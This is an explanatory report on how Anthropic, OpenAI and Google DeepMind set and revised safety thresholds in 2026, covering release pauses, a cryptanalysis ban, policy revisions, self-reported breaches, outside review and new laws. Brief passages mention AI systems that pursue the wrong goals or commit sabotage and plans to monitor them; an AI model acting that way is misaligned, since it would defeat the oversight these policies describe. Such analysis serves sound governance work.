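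This evidence suggests that Anthropic paused the release at its own discretion over concerns about misuse. Amodei describes the company's recent actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Outsiders do not yet know what score or test the classifiers must pass, and until Anthropic formalizes its approach, it could end the pause whenever it decides they are good enough.

#### Whether the AI research threshold caused it

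Earlier that month, Anthropic had declared that it had met a different threshold, the one for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the declaration, which Anthropic made in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November, before its shares began trading. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

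The policy does not require a pause at that point, although the timing could suggest that this is connected to the pause. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and from AI systems, do ambitious security research, and systematically assess its models' alignment. It also plans to test its safeguards more rigorously and publish its findings.

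Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors, and the strongest promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead. Amodei's essay suggests that it has no such lead, since he writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also does not cite competitors' stronger protections as a reason for the pause.

The threshold is more likely to have influenced the delay in pretraining. Amodei says Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models. Alignment and security are also two of the main subjects in the company's plan for the research threshold, which it had just declared met on the basis of future models. But Amodei does not mention the threshold as a cause. He calls the delay proactive and says no incident, or credible concern about one, led to it.

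There is also some doubt about when Anthropic crossed the research threshold. METR reviewed private data from Anthropic and concluded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models might plausibly have crossed it by 15 July, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If they had, this did not stop Anthropic from releasing several new models between July and November.

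#### How much the pause changes

Amodei presents the six-week delay as a considerable sacrifice in a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it will do little to slow the development of AI capabilities. In the group's model, the delay puts off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

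The estimate is so small partly because Anthropic is delaying only one stage of one model. Rojas reports that smaller-scale research and development continues, which Amodei expects will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security. If they improve the classifiers or make the weights harder to steal, the pause could reduce misuse even if it delays the next model by only days.

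The release pause affects misuse more directly, because people cannot misuse a model they don't have. The size of this effect depends on how much better the unreleased models are than those already available from Anthropic and its competitors, and Anthropic has not published that information. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the pause as one of several voluntary safety practices. Investors did not seem to consider these practices very costly, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

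### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

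Three days later, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* prohibited people from using Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which that cryptography depends. New safeguards on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 enforce the ban. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 6 in 100,000 sessions on Opus.

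People can still use Claude to add encryption to an app or repair faulty cryptographic code. Some legitimate researchers will lose help with their work, because the safeguards may block the design of new cryptography and related work in number theory and computational complexity. Anthropic has set no end date for the safeguards, though it plans to block fewer requests by mistake.

The restriction applies even to customers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, whereas in Project Glasswing the company gave defenders more access than everyone else. A likely reason is that defenders cannot fix a weakness in a widely used algorithm as easily as a flaw in one program. A browser's developer can send users an update, but replacing an algorithm means changing every system that uses it, and a leaked method could help attackers in the meantime.

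#### Whether any written threshold covered the findings

Anthropic's policy did not cover them because it has no cyber threshold. The company made the change through its usage policy, which sets the rules customers must follow, and did not mention a threshold.

OpenAI's Critical threshold does not fit the findings well, because a mathematical discovery can weaken an algorithm without giving anyone a working attack. The unreleased model might meet the threshold if it could turn the discovery into an attack on real systems, but OpenAI's latest models are already rated Critical, and the framework has no higher level that would require anything more.

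Google DeepMind was not part of the announcement, but its threshold might cover such a discovery because the threshold depends on the expected harm, not on the attackers' technique. An assessor would still have to estimate how likely attackers were to obtain the method and use it before organisations replaced the algorithm.

#### A possible connection with the November pause

According to Nolan, rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption were already circulating the weekend before Amodei published his essay. Anthropic had not confirmed them. The later announcement showed that the rumours had some basis, and the discovery may have caused the pause.

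The need for safeguards against cryptanalysis could have contributed to the release pause, since Anthropic might have wanted these misuse protections ready before it released a model with stronger mathematical abilities. But neither Amodei's explanation of the pause nor the announcement of the cryptanalysis ban mentions the other. The ban also applied to models that were already public, so it does not by itself show that Anthropic was ready to resume releases.

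### The withdrawal the government ordered

The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without using any company's threshold. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these events and also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

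An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government's actions amounted to a licensing system in practice.

The June withdrawal was the most disruptive of these restrictions for customers, because they lost models they were already using. It also happened regardless of whether Anthropic considered its safeguards adequate. The companies' own frameworks give no outside body the power to stop a release, but here the government had that power. However, it had not told companies in advance which model capabilities would lead it to act. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

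Amodei wants a more formal version of this power. In passages quoted by Lifland, he proposes letting the government block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". According to ABC News, one option he suggests is to block models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule would make the threshold public before anyone applied it, unlike the June order and Anthropic's own pause in November.

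Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too weak. The long argument over whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold supports that view. A regulator would face the same uncertain tests as the companies, though it would not lose sales by being cautious.

### Which restrictions a threshold decided

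The table sorts the cases by how much a written threshold contributed to each decision.

| Role of the threshold | Restriction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Caused it | Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out its weapons threshold, and treated Sonnet 4 differently on the same day |
| Caused it | High safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's framework required them before release |
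| Caused it | Astra's partial pause in August | OpenAI named the Critical threshold when it announced the pause |
| Shaped it | The terms of Astra's release | The framework required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI chose them |
| May have shaped it | Anthropic's delay in pretraining | It followed the research threshold and concerned the same subjects, but Anthropic stated no connection |
| Outside it | Project Glasswing | Anthropic had no cyber threshold |
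| Outside it | Anthropic's pause in general releases | Amodei cited the quality of the classifiers and no written threshold |
| Outside it | The ban on cryptanalysis | Anthropic used its usage policy |
| Outside it | The withdrawal of two Anthropic models | The government used export controls |

The thresholds that caused a restriction mostly led companies to add safeguards. Only Astra's led to a pause in development, and that pause was partial. None permanently kept a model from the public. The frameworks are meant to work this way, but these cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if it could not make a valuable model safe.

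Most of Anthropic's restrictions in 2026 fall outside its thresholds, partly because its greatest difficulties that year involved cyberattacks. The company still held back Mythos Preview, and did so more strictly than OpenAI later restricted Astra. The main difference was that outsiders could have predicted from OpenAI's framework that a model like Astra would lead to a pause of some kind, and could have criticised the company if it had carried on as normal. They could not have predicted Project Glasswing from Anthropic's policy, which contained no promise that the company would have broken by releasing Mythos Preview to everyone.

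## Changing thresholds, and checking that developers keep to them

Outsiders can hold a company to a threshold only while it stays in force, and developers often rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some edits only clarified the wording, as when Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that its threshold for automated research refers to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Other edits changed what the company must do when a model becomes dangerous.

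### Telling a correction from a retreat

A company may have a good reason to change a threshold, such as finding that a test was flawed or learning from experts that an attack is easier than they thought. It may also change a threshold because one of its models is about to cross it. Readers can seldom judge the motive, but they can ask whether the change weakens the requirements for the same model, and whether the company already knew that model's results when it made the change.

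Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once a model scores 70% on a test, and a new model scores 72%. The company then finds that some of the questions were faulty and raises the threshold to 80%. It may be right about the questions, but it might never have looked for faults if the model had scored 60%. It could remove most of the doubt by judging the current model under the old threshold and applying the new threshold only to later models.

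A footnote in Anthropic's policy shows how the test works. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the list of thieves from whom the company had to protect its models under its stricter security standard. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

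Anthropic therefore had to meet a weaker standard for the same model, and it had probably seen most of the model's test results by then. The change may still have been sensible, since few companies can reliably stop a skilled employee from stealing data. But Anthropic had set the stricter standard in advance and relaxed it just before having to meet it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026.

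| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or release of a dangerous model until safeguards make the risk acceptable | Certain protections whatever competitors do, and regular reports on whether benefits justify the risk |
| Safeguards for the higher weapons threshold | A stricter standard, "ASL-4", which Anthropic had yet to define | The 2025 protections, extended to more kinds of request |
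| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest research threshold | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |
| Cyberattacks | Under "ongoing assessment" | Removed |
| Future safety work | General plans | A published Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific but non-binding goals |

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had in place. They say the company used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if competitors were careless, but now starts from a lower level and promises more only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

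People disagree about how firm the old promise was. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise had been conditional all along, but that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and did not correct people who believed so. Those people now have a reason to discount the company's newer promises.

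#### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic says the old policy worked in some ways. It pushed the company to build better filters against weapons requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could not show whether they were safe or dangerous. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

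Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its higher standards easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. His 2024 primer had recommended early thresholds partly because a company would find them harder to change once it had a product to sell. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that giving up the implied promise to pause is the biggest change in the new version. He defends this change by describing how much effort the 2025 protections took and arguing that even higher security is out of reach for now. He also thinks sufficient regulation "isn't looking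 likely".

Anthropic also argues that its new policy makes it easier to report risk honestly. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have forced the company to add very expensive safeguards or pause. That gave it a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold, and so to give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

This is a serious argument, but it applies to any threshold that places a burden on a company. Other industries deal with the same incentive by having someone outside the company take the measurement. Anthropic mostly made crossing a threshold less burdensome and left the measurement to its own staff.

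#### What GovAI's researchers think of it

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research on the best models. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that each new model added little risk. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return.

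They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. A pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and a report in which the company calls the risk too high but releases the model anyway will not have the same effect. This worries them less than it does other critics, because they had never thought a pause was very likely.

Anthropic still paused the general release of new models nine months later. Dropping the promise therefore did not rule out pauses, but the company now decides the terms of any pause itself.

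Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, and the new version will show whether they were right about OpenAI.

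Their last complaint was that if the real problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In June 2026 the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases, Quartz (2026) reported. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it is more confident in some parts of the proposal than in others. The proposal covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, for which the company's own policy has no threshold.

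#### A research threshold that disappeared

Anthropic says it restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels. That seems right for the misuse thresholds, but it is less clear for one of the research thresholds, which concerned a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" describing the main risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and how it had reduced them.

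On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, for models that double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic made this change knowing that its models were close to the threshold, and the same model would now face weaker duties. The change also removed the fixed point at which Anthropic would have had to make its case. However, the company had already promised a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and its new Risk Reports cover some of the same topics.

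### How the weapons thresholds moved

Anthropic has rewritten its higher weapons threshold twice since the spring of 2025. The last column of the table gives the wording after the May 2026 revision.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
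| Size of the help | "Substantially uplift", for instance by speeding up existing work | "Significantly help" | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| What the attackers do | Develop weapons | Make or obtain weapons, and deploy them | Design a new agent and deploy it |
| Harm | Not specified | Far beyond COVID-19 | As bad as COVID-19, or worse |

Anthropic said it changed the wording in May, in version 3.3, to better track the threat that concerns it. A less deadly weapon now counts, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model must also do the work of a rare specialist, which is harder than giving significant help.

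Whether the duties are weaker therefore depends on the model. One that greatly speeds up a team of experts, but can't replace the best of them, might meet the older standard for help but not the current one. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 in similar terms in June 2026, when it found that the model could probably speed up expert teams but had not crossed the threshold. To reach the same finding under the February wording, Anthropic would have had to rely more on arguing that any weapon the model helped to make would not be far worse than COVID-19.

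The revision came only weeks before that verdict. If Anthropic already had results for Mythos 5 on 26 May, it could have settled any doubt by publishing a verdict under each wording. A different verdict would have made little practical difference, since crossing the threshold would have required broader filters but no delay.

Version 3.0 also narrowed the threshold for existing kinds of weapon. The older wording covered helping people with a basic technical background make and deploy any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The new wording covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so it may no longer cover a poison that would kill a few dozen people. This has not mattered so far, because Anthropic treats its stronger models as if they had crossed the threshold.

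#### The cyber threshold that Anthropic never set

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy covered cyberattacks but set no threshold for them. The company promised to keep testing whether its models could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", record any important results, and work out the threshold and safeguards in a later version of the policy. It also said it would consider releasing models with this ability in stages, or giving some users more access than others.

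Version 3.0 removed the entry without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided that cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Two months after the removal, the company gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws.

The removal ended a duty to test and record, so it did not free Mythos Preview from any limit. The timing was still unfortunate, because Anthropic dropped its plan to write a cyber threshold shortly before announcing the first model that would clearly have required one. It then improvised a restriction much like those the old entry had suggested.

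### OpenAI and Google DeepMind went in opposite directions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had thresholds for persuasion as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. The 2025 version removed the persuasion thresholds. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

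OpenAI had rated several models, including GPT-4o and o1, as Medium for persuasion. Under the old framework, it could release a Medium model but not one that was still High after safeguards. No released model had reached High, so OpenAI did not remove the threshold for the sake of a particular product. But under the new framework, a later model could be far more persuasive without reaching any threshold. The replacement measures cover particular uses and behaviour, and none specifies a level of ability at which OpenAI would withhold a model.

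Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. In April 2026 it added the tracked levels, so some models that previously needed no finding on their remaining risk now need one. This change makes the duties stricter for the same model, so what the company knew about its models at the time matters little.

### Breaches that companies report themselves

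Most of what the public knows about developers breaking their commitments comes from the developers themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. One was a lapse in establishing the required safety buffer. Another was finishing one round of tests three days late. Anthropic had also replaced a set of tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Finally, some tests had left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best result.

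Anthropic judged that the four shortfalls had not put anyone at much risk, which is plausible for models of that period. It responded to three of them by changing the policy. For example, it extended the maximum time between rounds of tests from three months to six, because rushed tests had been worse. For the fourth, weak testing methods, it improved its tracking without changing the rules. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way of monitoring compliance.

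Each of those changes may have improved the policy. But if a company usually relaxes a rule after failing to meet it, readers can learn less and less from a list of its breaches, because it has fewer firm rules left to break.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, a more serious failure than anything on the 2024 list. Employees might have noticed it sooner. The company made it easier for them to speak up in March 2026, when it published a new policy on reporting violations that added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something was a breach.

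A company that reports its own failures looks worse than one that keeps quiet about them, so readers who compare developers by their admitted breaches would punish the more honest ones.

### Outside review and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check. In one, a third party examines each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. This review can show that Anthropic published a report on time, but not that the report's conclusions were right.

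The other check covers the reasoning in the Risk Reports. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 requires an independent review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considers the published version significantly redacted. The reviewers then assess whether the missing passages would change the report's conclusions, and they publish their findings. Anthropic says that reviewers must know AI safety research well, have no major conflicts of interest and see the report with few or no redactions.

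"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, so in February no model required such a review. Anthropic was running pilots, however. A model that could help terrorists make a pathogen would not have required a review unless it could also do the work of a large research team. The requirement was least likely to apply to the misuse thresholds, where outside biology experts might have helped most.

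That may now be changing. Anthropic planned to have at least one "credible, candid and disinterested" outside party review its Risk Reports for models over the research threshold. It declared that threshold met in November 2026, so the next report should be reviewed as a matter of policy. In earlier reviews, METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold months before the company declared it, and MCNAIR criticised how few experts supported the finding on new weapons.

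Reviewers of a Risk Report have limited power over a release, because the report covers the models that are public when it appears. They usually judge decisions the company has already carried out, though they could still influence the next release.

In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report even when the policy does not require one, and it receives regular briefings. It must also approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, which matters because Anthropic could otherwise choose lenient ones. These powers only help if the trust uses them, and according to thezvi's commentary on the August 2026 report, it had not requested a review.

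Williams and Freund describe the arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework". The company replies that no well-established organisations exist to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund answer that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to found them.

### Studies that grade the frameworks

Outside researchers can compare the frameworks' contents. The simplest method is a checklist, like the one METR used for its count of twelve policies. A checklist shows what a policy leaves out, but it doesn't distinguish a vague threshold from a precise one.

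*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost every framework lacked clear numerical limits on risk.

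The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. A panel of outside experts reviews evidence on each company in six domains, including safety frameworks, and gives letter grades. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D-. The institute concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

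In the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of the six domains. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last.

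Anthropic kept first place in the same year that it gave up its promise to pause, and the institute cited its "comparatively established safety framework" as one reason for the ranking. A general decline can go unnoticed in a relative ranking, because a company that weakens its policy still ranks first if the others have weaker ones. A reader who wants to know whether Anthropic's thresholds became stricter or looser has to compare the versions of its policy.

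The grades also depend on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic had not explained how it chose its thresholds. The company said that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a current list of the specific weapons capabilities that would lead to stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations, including the US AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy makes sense because the list could guide an attacker, but it also means that Anthropic could change the list without the public noticing, and only those few organisations could object.

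These studies grade documents and disclosures, so they cannot establish that a threshold is at the right level or that a company kept to it. A company that closely follows a modest policy may score lower than one that ignores an impressive policy.

### What the laws add

Lawmakers now require developers to publish their safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that these frameworks are among four measures that recur in American and foreign legislation. It also finds that the strictest American state bills failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. This helps explain why the laws let companies set their own thresholds.

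| | What the developer must do | Who sets the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes its thresholds, and justify any material change within 30 days | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Meet duties similar to those in California and New York, with an independent audit every year from 2028 | The developer |
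| EU Code of Practice | Set measurable tiers of risk, and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | The developer, with at least one tier that the model has not reached |

Under California's law, a company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within a month, but it does not need anyone's permission. It could therefore raise a threshold the week before a release. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

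The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can discover that a company's filters were off for eleven months. But no state has set its own capability limit, so auditors can check a company only against the limits it set for itself.

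The EU Code comes closest to a rule on release, since its signatories agree not to proceed with a model unless they have found the risk acceptable, but they choose the criteria themselves. METR (2025) drew up a sample framework that companies can adapt, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that it does not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels", so a company could adopt a framework built around the legal requirements that METR itself considers too weak.

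Legal duties also change how companies word their commitments. A company that has promised to run tests every three months could in principle be penalized for a short delay, such as the three days by which Anthropic missed its deadline in 2024. A promise to test "regularly" carries much less risk. If regulators enforce the laws strictly but accept any threshold, companies are safest promising less. The effect on commitments therefore depends heavily on how California applies its law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

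### Proposals for a common scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would take the choice of thresholds away from developers. The document names no author or sponsor. It starts from the complaint that nuclear facilities fall into official hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, while AI companies write their own categories with almost no oversight.

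Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would model the scale on the nuclear categories and on the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens, which also inspired Anthropic's safety levels in 2023. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

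Under the proposal, teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check during development whether the safeguards matched the risk. Their role would be limited to national security, and they would stay out of business decisions and content moderation. Companies that sell AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also have to disclose known risks, and could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious ones.

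A common scale would solve several problems that arise when companies set their own thresholds. A model that can help a novice make a toxin would be at the same level no matter who built it. A company could not reduce its obligations by revising its policy. It would also gain nothing by pointing to a careless competitor, because the competitor would face the same rules.

Writing the levels is the hard part. A biosafety level depends largely on known properties of a pathogen, such as how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Nobody can yet measure with similar confidence how much a model adds to an attacker's chances, and the agencies would face the same ambiguous tests that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Six months is also very short, given that NIST's guidance on misuse, which sets no levels, was still a draft almost two years after its second version. The proposal also does not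 specify whether an examiner who finds the safeguards inadequate could stop a release.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that address that last point, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stricter state laws. A central dispute over another draft, the Great American AI Act, is whether federal rules should override those laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

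The White House has moved faster on checking developers than on thresholds. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is more than a year before Illinois requires them.

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in how Britain governs AI. The need to define the harms and the acceptable risks is at the top of the list. The list also includes the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of a power to stop dangerous models.
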